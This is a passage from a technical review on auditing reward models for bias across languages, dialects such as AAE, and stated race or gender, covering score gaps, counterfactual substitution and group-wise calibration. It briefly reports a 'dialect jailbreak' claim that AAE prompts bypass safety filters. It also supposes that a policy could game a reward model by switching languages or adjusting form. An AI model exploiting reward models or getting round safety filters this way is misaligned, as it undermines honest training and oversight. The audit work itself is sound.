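Adding language constants improved the fit significantly in 15 of the 16 combinations, so uncertainty does not explain the whole effect. For the Skywork Llama model on Chat-Hard, NLL alone explained 1.4 percent of the variation in scores, and adding language raised this to 20.5 percent. In the other combinations, language added between 1.0 and 8.5 percentage points.

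If uncertainty causes the effect, more surprising responses should also score higher within each language. They did on reasoning items, but on the two sets of chat items they tended to score lower for three of the four reward models. Uncertainty therefore does not have a consistent effect on individual scores, even though it correlates with the language averages.

A more basic problem with the NLL measure is that it is a sum over tokens, so it tends to be higher for languages that tokenizers split into more pieces. For URM's underlying Llama model, the total was 2.6 times as high in Hebrew as in English, but the average per token was almost the same (33.97 and 33.52), so nearly all of the difference came from the number of tokens. Zhou and colleagues argue that the total is the right measure because it reflects the whole text however the tokenizer divides it. Even so, these data cannot distinguish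 a model that favours unfamiliar languages from one that favours responses with more tokens.

The per-token values are also implausibly high. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and a model guessing among them at random would average about 11.8. An average near 33 suggests an error in the calculation or a different unit.

Other measures of uncertainty don't use token probabilities. URM predicts five qualities of a response, and languages in which these predictions differed more had higher scores. This is weak evidence, because URM computes its score from the same five predictions, and the arithmetic alone may make the score and the disagreement rise together. For two prompted judges, the researchers sampled five explanations per item and measured how much the explanations varied in meaning. Languages with more variation received higher ratings, with correlations of 0.65 and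 0.68. This supports the uncertainty explanation for judges, but the explanation remains largely unproven for trained reward models.

### Translating only the response

Zhou and colleagues changed the language of the prompt and response together, so their score gaps are between responses to different prompts. These gaps matter for a filter that pools conversations in several languages. Zhou and colleagues also suggest that a policy might learn to earn higher scores by switching languages. Their data do not show this, because a policy can choose the language of its answer but not the language of the user's question.

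The comparison that matters for training is the same-prompt gap, r(x_en, y_uk) − r(x_en, y_en). Suppose an English conversation scores −4, its Ukrainian translation scores 4, and the English question with the Ukrainian answer scores −9. The Ukrainian conversation scores eight points higher than the English one, but a policy that answered the English question in Ukrainian would lose five points.

Zhang and colleagues made this kind of comparison with five classifier reward models. They took 100 questions about cultural knowledge in each of ten languages, kept the prompt fixed and scored translations of the response. They converted each gap Δ, measured from the response in the prompt's own language, into a consistency score:

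consistency = e^(−k|Δ|).

A score of 1 means no gap, and the constant k sets how quickly the score falls as the gap grows. With k at 1, a gap of 0.5 points gives a score of 0.61 and a gap of 2 points gives 0.14. Models that did better on the researchers' cultural benchmark were generally more consistent, but the language of the response affected all five. The paper describes two of them, built on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, as biased towards English.

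The formula makes that claim hard to interpret. It uses the absolute value of the gap, so an English answer that scores two points above the original gets the same consistency score as one that scores two points below. An auditor who wants to predict what a policy will learn should publish the signed gaps. The formula also gives lower consistency scores to models whose reward scores cover a wider range, unless k is adjusted for each model.

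A good reward model should score an answer lower for being in a different language from the user's, except when the user has asked for a translation or writes in several languages. Most people who ask a question in Chinese want an answer they can read, and a Spanish answer is usually worse for them, however accurate it is. Users expect a reply in their own language much more than they expect one in their own dialect. Zhang and colleagues hold that a reward model should give equivalent responses the same score in every language, but perfect consistency of that kind would ignore this preference.

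In a second experiment, the researchers compared translation with other changes by making separate versions of 300 responses in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. They altered a central cultural fact, removed the culture's name, translated the response into a randomly chosen language, or rephrased it. The strongest classifier's scores, based on Qwen3 8B, changed most when the fact changed, while the four weaker classifiers' scores changed more with the superficial edits. A policy trained on the weaker classifiers' scores might gain more by adjusting an answer's form than by correcting it, but the experiment measured only how much the scores changed, not whether they rose.

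Prompted judges provide more direct evidence of a preference for English. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had judges choose between an English answer and one in another language. With the question in the other language, it measured how much more often they chose correctly when the right answer was in English than when it was not. The difference would be zero for a judge that ignored language and 100 percentage points for one that always picked English. Some judges almost always preferred English, and for others the preference depended on the language.

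This can be consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that judges gave English conversations some of the lowest ratings, because a judge can rate English conversations strictly and still pick the English answer when comparing two answers to the same question. The two studies used different tasks, so they do not show that any one judge does both. A developer who labels training pairs with a judge that rates English strictly should still check whether it favors English answers in direct comparisons.

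Auditors could run the same test on trained reward models using existing texts. M-RewardBench has each prompt and both responses in every language, so an auditor can pair a Ukrainian question with its answers in either Ukrainian or English. Comparing scores for the same answer in both languages would show whether the model rewards a switch to English. A harder test would compare the good Ukrainian answer with the bad English one. If the English answer scored higher, the model would be rewarding the policy for a worse answer in a language the user had not chosen.

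## Changing who the user is while the answer stays the same

Dialect only hints at who a user is, but people sometimes say it outright, as in one of Demir and colleagues' test prompts: "I'm a black person. How do I achieve a long term savings goal?" To test whether such a statement affects a reward model's scores, an auditor changes only the words that name the group, here replacing "black" with "white", and compares the scores. Researchers call this method counterfactual substitution because the new version represents what the same person would have written as a member of another group.

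Swapping one word that names a group barely changes grammar, spelling or length, so it avoids most of the problems of rewriting text in AAE. The word's position matters more than these small changes, because naming a group in the response produces a same-prompt gap, while naming it in the prompt produces a cross-prompt gap, which has no defined zero point.

### A self-description before the answer

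In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) kept the question the same and added a short sentence before the answer. They used "I am a woman." or "I am a man." for gender, and "I am black.", "I am white." or "I am hispanic." for race. They trained reward models on public preference data, then had each model choose between two copies of an answer that differed only in this prefix.

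They summarize the results with two measures. For prefixes p₁ and p₂,

winrate deviation = (share of answers for which the copy with p₁ beats the copy with p₂) − 0.5

accuracy deviation = (accuracy with p₁ on the better answer and p₂ on the worse one) − (accuracy with no prefixes).

A model that ignored the prefixes would score zero on both. The table shows results for a reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on a Reddit legal advice forum, where upvotes determined which comment counted as better. Without prefixes, the model was right 79 percent of the time.

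| Prefixes compared | How often the first won | Accuracy change with the first on the better answer | Accuracy change with the first on the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, none | 98.8% | +9.0 points | −18.0 points |
| Man, none | 93.0% | +1.6 | −3.7 |
| Woman, man | 90.5% | +5.8 | −9.2 |
| Black, none | 99.4% | +8.0 | −15.2 |
| White, none | 90.6% | +0.8 | −4.7 |
| Black, white | 79.4% | +7.2 | −10.2 |

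An answer that began "I am a woman." scored higher than the same answer without that sentence 98.8 percent of the time. That figure measures how consistent the preference was, but not how strong.

The accuracy deviation is a better indicator of how strong a prefix's effect is, because it sets that effect against a real difference in quality. "I am a man." beat no prefix in 93.0 percent of comparisons but never changed accuracy by more than four points, so its bonus was usually smaller than the better answer's lead. Using "I am a woman." with the worse answer cut accuracy from 79 to about 61 percent.

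Comparing a version with a prefix to one without combines two effects, since the prefix names a group and also adds a sentence. On an advice forum, readers may upvote commenters who introduce themselves before sharing their experience, and a reward model could learn to favour any self-introduction. The prefix sets contain no neutral sentence, such as "I am a person.", to test this. Comparing "I am a woman." with "I am a man." avoids the problem, and the "I am a woman." version still won 90.5 percent of the time.

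The prefix also describes the person answering, not the person asking. A Reddit commenter can truthfully write "I am a woman.", but a chatbot cannot. Kumar and colleagues call the prefixes a diagnostic tool and say the prefixes do not reflect how users usually write. Their models take both answers in one input. An ordinary reward model scores one answer at a time, so the size of the effect may be different there.

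### How the preferred group changes with the data

The direction of the preference depended on the training data. Kumar and colleagues used four Reddit advice forums and Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with a chatbot:

| Training data | Who wrote the answers | Order of gender prefixes | Order of race prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit forums | People | Woman ahead of both man and none | Black, Hispanic, white, none |
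| Anthropic-HH | A language model | None, then woman, then man (woman and man close) | None and white about level, then Hispanic, then Black |

The race results were noisier than the gender results, but the order of the three groups reversed between models trained on Reddit and models trained on Anthropic-HH. An auditor who tested only the Reddit models would conclude that reward models favour Black speakers, the opposite of what they would conclude from the Anthropic-HH models alone.

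The direction of the bias depended less on the choice of language model. Before preference training, the researchers asked the underlying models which copy was better, and the models' preferences differed. Flan-T5-Large strongly preferred "white" to "hispanic", for example, and Falcon-7B did the reverse. After training on the Reddit data, the reward models built from them largely agreed. Kumar and colleagues conclude that most of the bias comes from the preference data. In the study by Christian, Thompson and colleagues, by contrast, differences between Llama and Gemma survived identical preference training. Both findings can hold, since preference data may change a model's response to a short, conspicuous prefix more easily than its general preference for certain words.

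Across seven models trained on the legal-advice data, the average winrate deviation ranged from 0.32 to 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5. Average accuracy deviations ranged from 2 to 14 points. These averages can obscure large effects because they include combinations in which both answers have the same prefix or none. For Llama 2 7B with the gender prefixes, one combination lowered accuracy by 18 points, but the average deviation was 5.3 points.

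Kumar and colleagues suggest that larger models resist prefixes better, citing Llama 2 13B. Its winrate deviations were lower than those of the 7B version, but its average accuracy deviations were higher, at 5.8 points against 5.3 for gender and 7.7 against 5.4 for race. Comparing two sizes of one model provides little evidence either way.

### Naming the group in the prompt

Demir and colleagues changed the prompt and kept the response identical, which is closer to what happens when a user states their race or gender. They used a language model, Kimi K2.5, to build pairs of prompts from public sources that include medical questions and general chatbot requests. If a prompt already mentioned race or gender, the model swapped the term. Otherwise it added a brief description of the person concerned.

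The audit used the 1,737 prompt pairs in which, according to the researchers' labels, race or gender should make no difference. A small chatbot wrote 16 responses to each prompt. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model, scored each response twice, once with the prompt it answered and once with the other prompt in the pair. The researchers kept only responses without gendered words or the racial terms "black" and "white", so that the text was the same both times.

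| | Average shift | How often the "white" or "male" prompt scored higher | Shift for responses written for the "white" or "male" prompt | Shift for responses written for the "black" or "female" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 0.243 | 69.0% | 0.331 | 0.153 |
| **Gender** | 0.236 | 73.8% | 0.379 | 0.088 |

On average, the same response scored 0.243 points higher when the prompt said "white" instead of "black", and 0.236 points higher when it said "male" instead of "female".

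Ignoring the sign, changing the race in the prompt moved the score by 0.508 points on average. This is larger than the average shift with the sign included, because the change did not always favour the same group. Combined with the other figures, it implies that when the "black" prompt scored higher, it did so by about 0.43 points.

### A constant part and a bonus

The shift was larger for responses that the chatbot had written for the "white" or "male" prompt. Demir and colleagues use this to divide it into two parts. One is a constant preference, A, for the "white" or "male" prompt. The other is a bonus, B, that a response receives under the prompt it was written for. For race,

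A + B = 0.331 (responses written for the "white" prompt)
A − B = 0.153 (responses written for the "black" prompt).

Adding the two lines and halving gives A, and subtracting them and halving gives B:

A = (0.331 + 0.153) / 2 = 0.242
B = (0.331 − 0.153) / 2 = 0.089.

For gender, the same steps give A = (0.379 + 0.088) / 2 ≈ 0.234 and B = (0.379 − 0.088) / 2 ≈ 0.146. The constant part, A, is about 0.24 in both cases, while the bonus, B, is about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender.

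The two parts differ in how much they reveal. The constant part compares scores under different prompts, so it includes the arbitrary offset that preference training leaves free. The bonus has no such problem. Let y_w and y_b stand for responses written for the "white" prompt x_w and the "black" prompt x_b. Then

2B = [ r(x_w, y_w) − r(x_b, y_w) ] − [ r(x_w, y_b) − r(x_b, y_b) ]
= [ r(x_w, y_w) − r(x_w, y_b) ] − [ r(x_b, y_w) − r(x_b, y_b) ].

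Each bracket in the second line compares two responses to one prompt, so the offsets cancel, as they do in the adaptation measure M for dialect. Changing the prompt from "black" to "white" raises the score of y_w relative to y_b by 2 × 0.089, or about 0.18 points. For gender, the change is 0.29 points. If the two responses tied under the "female" prompt, the one written for the "male" prompt would lead by 0.29 points under the "male" prompt, which implies that people would choose it 57 percent of the time.

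GRPO therefore cancels the constant part but not the bonus, whereas both parts affect a filter with a fixed cut-off.

Other responses might produce a different bonus. The researchers fine-tuned the chatbot on conversations that never mention people, so it probably tailored its answers less than a typical chatbot would. The audit also left out responses that named the group, where tailoring is most obvious. Both choices could make the bonus look smaller than it would be in practice. However, the chatbot and the reward model were both built on Qwen3 models and may reflect the same assumptions about what suits each group, which could make the bonus look larger.

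### Swapping words in the response

Many responses do mention the person's gender or race, and to include those responses, an auditor has to change them along with the prompt. Otherwise, a response about "her doctor" would lose points under the "male" prompt just for using the wrong pronoun. Demir and colleagues wrote a program to make these changes, which they also use in training.

The program replaces whole words from a fixed list, such as "mother" with "father", "she" with "he" and "Ms." with "Mr." For race it swaps only "black" and "white". It makes all the replacements in one pass, so "men and women" becomes "women and men" instead of "men and men". It uses the neighbouring words to choose whether "her" becomes "him" or "his", so "I gave her the report, and her manager approved it" becomes "I gave him the report, and his manager approved it." Running the program twice restores the original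 text.

The program skips quotations, code, web and email addresses, and fixed phrases in which the word does not describe a person, such as "Black Friday", "White House" and "white wine". Otherwise, advice to a Black entrepreneur about Black Friday would become advice about White Friday, and the reward model might lower the score because the phrase makes no sense.

The program does not change names or other implied cues. If a response calls the user "Maria", the name stays when the prompt changes from female to male, and the reward model may score the mismatch lower. The prompt-swap test treats such a response as unchanged, so part of the measured bonus could come from leftover names rather than a preference for tailored advice. The same problem occurs when a response recommends a historically Black university and gives only its name.

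Swapping every gendered word can also change too much. "His advice to his son was to trust himself" becomes "Her advice to her daughter was to trust herself", which changes the child's gender as well as the parent's. A language model could tell the two people apart and also handle names. Demir and colleagues decided against one because running it on every response in training would be expensive and it might introduce demographic changes of its own. An audit involves far fewer texts, so using a language model with human checks is realistic.

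### When the responses should differ

Equal treatment is not always the right standard. A list of notable women directors answers a question about female filmmakers and fails to answer one about male filmmakers. A good reward model should rank it above a list of men under one prompt and below it under the other, which amounts to a large bonus for the response written for the prompt. Demir and colleagues therefore sorted their 2,582 pairs into three classes:

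| Class | What good responses to the two prompts have in common | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | The same advice, depth, tone and assumed ability | Cooking instructions for a Black or white user | 1,737 |
| Dependent | Less, because the correct content changes | Notable female or male filmmakers | 379 |
| Agnostic | Either approach is acceptable | Advice before a blind date | 466 |

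A pair counts as dependent if one version is factually impossible, if the answer must list different people, if the attribute changes a health or risk assessment, or if the request is about a resource that differs between groups. Whoever applies this label must name the specific content that would change. Positively framed requests count as invariant by default, and unclear cases count as agnostic.

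These rules leave room for disagreement. The savings question is in the invariant class, yet a person who volunteers "I'm a black person" may want advice on lending discrimination or local programs. The invariant class also includes a question about which Disneyland rides a male or female ten-year-old would enjoy. Gift recommendations are in the agnostic class, and it is hard to see why ride recommendations should be classified differently.

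The language model GPT-5.6 Sol applied the labels, following a policy that Demir and colleagues had developed with experts. This makes the labelling consistent but does not establish what users would want. The researchers acknowledge that the classes rest on contestable value judgments. They plan to release the prompt pairs but not the scoring rubrics or data splits, because they do not want to present their judgments as ground truth.

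The labels affect the size of the measured bias because the prompt-swap test used only pairs labeled invariant. Suppose a tenth of the race pairs needed different answers, and the bonus on those pairs was 0.5 points. Those pairs would contribute 0.05 to the average, more than half of the 0.089 measured for race. An auditor could have members of both groups relabel a sample, then recalculate the bonus without the pairs whose labels they dispute.

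### Questions that only some groups ask

Even with perfect labels, a swap test misses differences between groups that swapping cannot create. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, object that counterfactual tests assume that users state their group and that every group asks the same questions. A reward model that ignored every word for race or gender would pass such a test, but it could still give good answers lower scores on the subjects that one group asks about most.

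Their alternative is to compare the average scores a reward model gives to good answers to each group's own questions. They used eight academic fields, including physics and economics, as the groups. Each prompt asked for an abstract to fit a paper's title, and the answers were 2,000 published abstracts per field. All eight reward models they tested gave significantly different average scores to different fields.

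This design detects differences that substitution misses, but its results are harder to interpret because it assumes that the abstracts are equally good in every field and because each score includes an arbitrary constant that depends on the prompt. Song and colleagues measure unfairness by dividing the gap between the highest and lowest group averages by the overall mean, so adding a constant to every score changes the result. If group averages run from 1 to 2 with a mean of 1.5, the result is 67 percent. Adding 10 points to every score would reduce it to 9 percent without changing any ranking.

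Their conclusion that the best reward models are also fairer relies on this measure. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the top model on RewardBench at the time, had one of the smallest gaps, at 12 percent of its mean. But it had the second-largest disparity of the eight models by the F-statistic, which compares differences between groups with the variation within them and is unaffected by adding a constant to every score.

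### The same test on images

Image generators also rely on reward models, which score how well a picture matches a text prompt or how much people would like it. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the text prompt fixed and compared the scores of pictures that differed mainly in the apparent race or gender of the person shown.

HPS and ImageReward, two models trained on human preferences, ranked pictures of white people highest and pictures of Asian people lowest on average, even when the prompt used a negative word such as "dishonest". VQAScore, which measures how well the picture fits the text, ranked pictures of white people highest for positive descriptions but much lower for negative ones. A test with only positive prompts would not have revealed this difference between the models.

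For prompts that named an occupation, the gender gap tended to follow the US workforce, with pictures of women scoring higher in jobs that more women hold. Pictures of men still scored higher in many jobs held mostly by women, but pictures of women did not score higher in any job held mostly by men. Some of the matched pictures also differed in earrings, facial hair or background. Text audits can avoid this problem, because an auditor can change one word and know that everything else is identical.

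### Why a named group and a dialect can give different results

A reward model that gives an answer the same score whether the user says "I'm Black" or "I'm white" may still penalize AAE. The language models that Hofmann and colleagues tested showed less bias when a prompt named the group than when it used the dialect.

The two cues also convey different things. Developers and labelers can easily recognize the word "Black" and treat it with care, whereas dialect is spread across grammar and spelling, and a reward model may treat those features as signs of informality or error. People seldom mention their race when asking for advice, so a user who does may be signalling that it matters to the answer. Writing in AAE doesn't send that signal, because it may be how the person normally writes.

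In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared both cues by having two chatbots complete sentences from Wikipedia. One version of the instruction began "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", and another was in AAE and stated no identity. With the stated identity, Gemma 3 12B failed to complete about 630 of roughly 2,200 sentences, usually because it asked for the full prompt or otherwise evaded the task. It failed on 116 with the AAE instruction. The other chatbot, Qwen3-VL 8B, completed every sentence with both instructions.

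Haq and Saldías's control condition suggests that stating an identity raised the number of evasions, and that dialect did little to lower it. A plain SAE instruction with no stated identity produced 95 evasions, slightly fewer than the AAE instruction. Haq and Saldías describe the result as a "dialect jailbreak" that bypasses safety filters, but explicit safety refusals were also rare, with 38 across all conditions. The comparison still shows that stated identity and dialect are not interchangeable cues, although it tested only one fixed instruction in each dialect.

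Naming a dialect can lead models to stereotype a writer more than showing them text in that dialect. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) asked ten language models to decide, for example, which of two writers should apply for a job as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker. Some prompts stated that a writer used a dialect such as Alemannic or Bavarian, and others showed a passage in that dialect. Results for the two kinds of prompt differed significantly in 52 of 60 comparisons, and in 88 percent of those the models stereotyped the writer more when the prompt named the dialect.

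That is the reverse of what Hofmann and colleagues found for race. One possible reason is that developers have trained models to avoid explicit racism but not prejudice against dialect speakers, which Bui and colleagues say safety work has largely overlooked. "Speaks Bavarian" and "is Black" are both explicit labels, so the effect of naming a group may depend on whether developers anticipated that label.

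None of these three studies tested reward models, and the audits that did used one cue at a time. An auditor could combine the cues by writing each question in SAE and in AAE, each with and without "I'm Black". The reward model would score the same two answers, one better than the other, under all four versions. The better answer's lead is a same-prompt gap in each version, so the four leads can be compared directly. If the lead shrank only in the AAE versions, the dialect would be responsible, and if it shrank only in the versions with "I'm Black", the stated race would be responsible.

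## Checking calibration group by group

A reward model may score a better answer above a worse one by a smaller margin when the user writes in AAE. The smaller margin is correct if people are also more divided about those answers. Score gaps cannot show whether it is correct because they involve no human judgments, and accuracy cannot because it uses only the direction of each score difference. A calibration check tests whether the differences are the right size.

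*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains why the size matters. If a reward model is well calibrated, developers can use a policy's reward to predict how often people will prefer it to a reference model. According to the paper, this holds only if the scores lie within the range that the calibration check covered and the crowdworkers who supplied the labels represent the model's users well. The crowdworkers may not represent AAE speakers well, so calibration needs to be checked separately for those speakers.

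Calibration concerns score differences between responses to the same prompt, so a reward model could be calibrated in every language and still produce the unequal acceptance rates that Zhou and colleagues found.

### What counts as calibrated

For each pair of responses to a prompt, let p be the implied probability that people prefer the higher-scored one:

p = σ( r(x, y_high) − r(x, y_low) ).

This is always between 0.5 and 1. The model is calibrated for a group g if, for every value of p,

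P( people prefer y_high | predicted probability = p, group = g ) = p.

In every group, people should prefer the higher-scored response in about 80 percent of pairs with p near 0.8. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal definition of this kind for rankings of any length, though without separate groups.

An observed rate of 80 percent could mean that raters split 80 to 20 on every pair, or that they were unanimous on every pair and preferred the model's favoured response on 80 pairs out of 100. The definition above accepts both. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard, under which the prediction for each pair must match the share of annotators who prefer that response. They train several reward models and use the share of models that favour a response as the prediction.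 Testing this standard requires several ratings per pair, instead of the single rating that is enough for the weaker one.

### Comparing predictions with choices

The auditor first sorts each group's pairs into bins by predicted probability, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7. Within each bin, the auditor compares the average prediction with the share of pairs in which people preferred the higher-scored response. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the differences, giving more weight to fuller bins:

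ECE for group g = Σ over bins of (pairs in bin / pairs in group) × | observed rate − average prediction |.

Because the formula uses absolute values, it does not show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident. An audit should also publish the signed difference for each bin.

Preference datasets usually list the chosen response first, which can spoil the calculation. An auditor who calculated the probability for that response would find an observed rate of 100 percent in every bin, because people chose it by definition. Putting the higher-scored response first avoids this. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) had a related problem. Its data always put the preferred item second, so its ten-bin calibration plots cover only half of the probability range.

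ECE also tends to be higher in small samples, since random error in either direction adds to it. With 50 pairs in a bin at 0.80, even a perfectly calibrated model would miss the observed rate by about 4.5 points on average, compared with about one point with 1,000 pairs. An audit with fewer AAE pairs than SAE pairs could therefore report worse calibration for AAE when there is no real difference. Repeatedly drawing SAE samples the same size as the AAE sample makes the two figures comparable.

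### One bin, two groups

Suppose an auditor collects conversations in SAE and AAE and has speakers of each variety judge their own. The results for pairs with predictions near 0.80 are invented:

| | Predicted rate | Observed rate | Score difference in the model | Score difference that fits the observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SAE** | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1.39 | 1.32 |
| **AAE** | 0.80 | 0.68 | 1.39 | 0.75 |

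The last two columns convert the rates to score differences with ln( p / (1 − p) ). The model is almost exactly right for SAE and 12 points overconfident for AAE. To correct this bin, the auditor multiplies the AAE score differences by

0.75 / 1.39 ≈ 0.54.

The predicted probability for AAE then falls from 0.80 to 0.68, which matches people's choices.

Multiplying by a positive number never changes which response scores higher. The observed rates are also the model's accuracy in this bin, because they measure how often people preferred the higher-scoring response. Accuracy therefore stays at 79 percent in SAE and 68 percent in AAE after the correction. The model's confidence now matches its accuracy, but it still ranks a larger share of AAE pairs than SAE pairs incorrectly.

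Part of that remaining gap may be unavoidable. If AAE speakers split 68 to 32 on these pairs, no model could do better. If nine in ten agreed on each pair, the 68 percent would reflect the model's mistakes. Collecting several ratings for each pair in a sample would distinguish the two cases.

The same multiplier may not suit other bins. If the model predicted 0.60 for another set of AAE pairs and people's actual rate was 0.58, the right multiplier there would be 0.80. Using 0.54 would lower the prediction to 0.55 and make the model underconfident.

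### How many pairs a bin needs

For a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus m around an observed rate p, the number of pairs needed in a bin is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

At p = 0.80 and m = 0.05, this gives 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 pairs. At the AAE group's observed rate of 0.68, the same precision requires about 335 pairs.

Those figures are for one bin in one group. Covering the range from 0.5 to 1 with five bins would take about 1,290 pairs per group if each bin got exactly the number it needs. In practice the pairs are spread unevenly across the range, so the auditor must either collect more or set the bin boundaries so that each bin holds the same number of pairs.

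Comparing groups requires even more data. With 246 pairs in each group, the 11-point gap between 0.79 and 0.68 has an interval from about 3 to 19 points, so the gap is probably real but could be small. The formula also assumes the pairs are independent, so an auditor with several pairs per prompt should resample whole prompts, as they would for a score gap.

### What published studies have checked

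No published audit appears to have checked a reward model's calibration by dialect. Mire and colleagues measured accuracy and score gaps, which cannot show whether a model is overconfident on AAE text.

Thies and colleagues checked the overall calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of four responses. Models with lower calibration error tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect, which is a reason not to infer good calibration from good accuracy. The correlation was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. They suggest that quality varies more gradually in safety and staying on topic, whereas one small error can ruin a mathematical answer. They did not report results by demographic group or variety of English.

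The nearest result for a dialect comes from text annotation. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) found that Jev, a model that labels text, was better calibrated on a task in Indian English than it typically was on comparable tasks, though the paper had predicted the opposite. Jev's calibration error was 0.063 on the Indian English task and had a median of 0.157 on seven comparable tasks. Jev also had the lowest error of the 22 models tested on the Indian English task, and the next lowest was 0.181.

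The task had only 266 items, and with so few spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an error of around 0.06. Jev's result is therefore consistent with excellent calibration, though it covers only one dialect and a different kind of model. It shows that an auditor should measure calibration on a dialect instead of assuming it will be poor.

### Whose judgments are the standard

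A calibration check needs human choices to compare with the predictions, and the result depends on who makes them. Reusing the labels from the SAE texts takes the least work, but any label that no longer holds after the text is rewritten would distort the observed rate, as it distorts accuracy. Mire and colleagues note that some RewardBench labels record no human choice, because its developers paired a strong language model with a weak one and counted the strong model's response as preferred. An observed rate based on those labels doesn't measure human preferences.

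New labels from general annotators would solve both problems but could introduce another. Mire and colleagues cite research showing that people who do not speak AAE often hear it as obscene or offensive, and that annotators' attitudes affect their labels in subjective tasks. Suppose such annotators prefer the SAE wording of an answer 75 percent of the time and AAE speakers prefer it 55 percent of the time. A reward model that predicts 75 percent is calibrated to the annotators but 20 points off for AAE speakers. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) defines calibration relative to a target population and a particular distribution of comparisons, so calibration on one distribution may not hold on another.

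Pooling everyone's labels favours the largest group. If a group with 90 percent of the labellers prefers a response 80 percent of the time, and a group with the other 10 percent prefers it 50 percent of the time, the pooled rate is 77 percent. A model that learns this rate is off by 3 percentage points for the majority and 27 for the minority. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves more generally that the minimum mismatch between a single reward model and a group grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its weight in the data falls.

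For a model that serves AAE speakers, labels from AAE speakers are the most relevant standard, but those labels will vary with the situation. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye et al., 2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans, who wanted to choose when a language model uses AAE. They tended to prefer mainstream English as the default in formal settings and were more interested in AAE in informal ones. An auditor should therefore record the setting of each conversation and avoid averaging across formal and informal settings.

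Even within one setting, group membership only partly predicts preferences. Halpern and colleagues point out that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that very narrow groups may have too little data. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) offers one way to work with limited data. Its statistical model starts from a shared baseline and adds adjustments for each rater's age, ethnicity and politics, so each rater contributes to the estimates for several groups at once. The method compares whole chatbots, so an auditor would have to adapt it to individual responses.

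If a language model replaced the human raters, its labels would also need to be checked group by group. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared a language model's labels with individual people's labels in three datasets. In one, the model disagreed with Black evaluators 38 percent of the time and with evaluators from other ethnic groups 23 to 30 percent of the time. The other two datasets showed no difference between groups. The model's rate of disagreement may therefore vary by group on some tasks, and only human labels can show which tasks those are.

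If the two groups of raters disagree about the same pairs, no single score can be right for both. When 75 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other prefer a response, any one prediction must be off by at least 7.5 percentage points for one of them. Reporting calibration against each group separately would at least show which group's preferences the model predicts less accurately.

### Whose opinions reward models match

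Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared reward models with groups of people using survey questions. The study covered seven open reward models, with most of the data gathered in 2024. Each model scored every possible answer c to a question q, and Elle converted the scores into shares:

share for answer c = exp( r(q, c) ) / Σ exp( r(q, c′) ), summed over all answers c′.

With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, and the question's free constant cancels out. Elle measured how closely the shares matched the answers of 60 demographic groups to 493 questions from US opinion surveys. A second comparison used PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbot conversations. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

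The choice of model mattered more than the choice of group. On PRISM, the match with all respondents combined ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. The order of the groups was more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models on the survey questions. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best. The correlation between models was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties but only 0.3 for ethnic groups, so the study gives little sign of a shared ranking by ethnicity.

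The match also depends on the scale of a model's scores. Suppose 60 percent of a group answer yes to a question. A model that scores "yes" 0.1 points higher than "no" gives "yes" 52 percent, and a model that scores it 3 points higher gives it 95 percent. The first model is closer to the group, although its preference may be mostly noise. A model with nearly equal scores for all answers would also match evenly divided groups best, whatever their views. That could explain part of the agreement between models, and it fits Elle's finding that groups with more extreme politics had some of the poorest matches.

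Elle also tested whether describing a group in the prompt brought the scores closer to that group's opinions. The three ways of describing the group had small effects, and most models matched the groups better without a description. Describing the user's group to a reward model therefore seems an unreliable way to improve its calibration for that user.

These results suggest that reward models match the opinions of some groups better than those of others. They do not show how often AAE speakers would agree with a predicted preference, because they concern opinions rather than choices between chatbot answers. A person can hold a firm view on gun laws and still prefer a balanced reply.

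### Unequal averages on unmatched texts

Unequal average scores, like those Song and colleagues found across academic fields, are much weaker evidence of unfair treatment than a calibration gap. A model could score physics abstracts two points higher than economics abstracts on average and still predict readers' choices perfectly within each field. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, warns against reading a raw reward score as an absolute measure of value, which is how comparing averages across prompts treats it.

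The abstracts may also differ between fields in length, notation and style. With 2,000 texts per field, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation is statistically significant, so it is unsurprising that at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields differed significantly for every model.

Song and colleagues see the similarity of the models' patterns as a sign of systematic unfairness. The field averages of five models correlated above 0.8 with those of Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. But real differences between the texts could produce the same agreement, and the other two models had correlations of −0.26 and −0.74. A calibration test would give researchers in each field two abstracts for the same title and compare their choices with the model's predictions. This comparison would work even if physics and economics abstracts were not equally good.

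### Many overlapping groups

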